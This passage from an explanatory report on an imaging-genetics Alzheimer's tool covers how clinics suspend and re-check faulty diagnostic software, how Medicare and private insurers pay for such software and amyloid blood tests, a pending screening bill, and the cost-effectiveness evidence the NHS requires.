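During a suspension, the software should keep running silently so staff can see whether the fault continues. Doctors would review everyone who had received an estimate since the last successful check, and the clinic would tell the manufacturer about the fault and the regulator about any serious harm. The tool would have to pass the silent run again before doctors could resume using it.

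### What Medicare pays for

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, generally pays for tests that are reasonable and necessary for diagnosing or treating an illness. FDA authorisation does not guarantee payment, and a new tool usually needs its own billing code and rate.

Medicare is still working out how to pay for diagnostic software. In July 2026 the agency that runs it proposed an interim policy for a category called Software as a Medical Service (Reed Smith, *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*). Medicare would pay for the software separately instead of including its cost in the payment for another procedure, according to the law firm WSGR. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare payment, reports that the proposal covered 36 billing codes and would keep 21 of them near their 2026 rates until the agency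 chose a permanent method. The agency finalised the wider hospital payment rule in early November, according to Muoio (2026) in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*. A hospital should check that rule for its tool's code and rate before budgeting for income from the tool.

Competing blood tests are further along. The FDA had cleared four by September, according to Park's *Who Should Get a Blood Test for Alzheimer's Disease?* (2026). Medicare's 2026 price for each of six amyloid and tau laboratory codes is $116 or $128, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2025). In 2023, Medicare ended its national rule limiting amyloid PET coverage to clinical trials and left coverage to regional contractors, as Citeline's *CMS Expects 'Consistent' Coverage Of Amyloid PET Scans Even Without National Standard* explains. Private cover is also tied to symptoms. Avalon's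 coverage policy, *Biochemical Markers of Alzheimer Disease and Dementia* (2026), accepts a p-tau217 blood test for people with suspected Alzheimer's disease or MCI if the FDA has authorised the test.

The Alzheimer's Association told Congress in March 2026 that Medicare cannot by law cover dementia screening tests for people without symptoms. A bill, U.S. Congress' *Alzheimer's Screening and Prevention Act of 2025* (2025), would allow Medicare to cover FDA-authorised tests for the pre-symptomatic and early stages from January 2028. As introduced, the bill covers blood tests and equivalent tests based on blood or other samples from the body, so a tool that depends mainly on an MRI scan might not qualify. None of the cleared blood tests is indicated for people without symptoms, so their makers would first need new authorisations.

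The bill had not become law by 3 December 2026. Congressman Paul Tonko's *Representatives Tonko, Buchanan; Senators Collins, Cortez Masto, Warner Call for Inclusion* (2026) lists 246 cosponsors in the House, 60 in the Senate, and a 40–0 vote in a House committee. The bill's sponsors were asking congressional leaders to add it to a year-end health package.

### What the NHS needs to see

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) pays for care from a fixed budget, so a new test has to be worth more than other uses of the money. The Independent reports that only 2% of people at memory clinics have a PET scan or lumbar puncture to confirm Alzheimer's, so a £100 blood test would add to the cost of most assessments. The NHS needs evidence that patients would gain enough to justify it.

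The ADAPT trial is collecting evidence to show that a blood test for Alzheimer's is accurate and cost-effective, according to the Alzheimer's Society's *UK trial launches to transform Alzheimer’s diagnosis with simple blood test*. Participants complete the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on health-related quality of life, five times over 15 months. NICE, which advises the NHS in England on value for money, prefers this questionnaire for estimating how much health a treatment or test adds. The team also records participants' use of health and social care, and economists at the London School of Economics will analyse the results.

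An imaging-genetics tool would need the same kind of data and would start further behind. Its maker would have to show what patients gain beyond a p-tau217 test, at a price that covers genotyping and counselling. ADAPT excludes people with normal cognition, so even a clearly positive result would not support paying for forecasts for healthy people.
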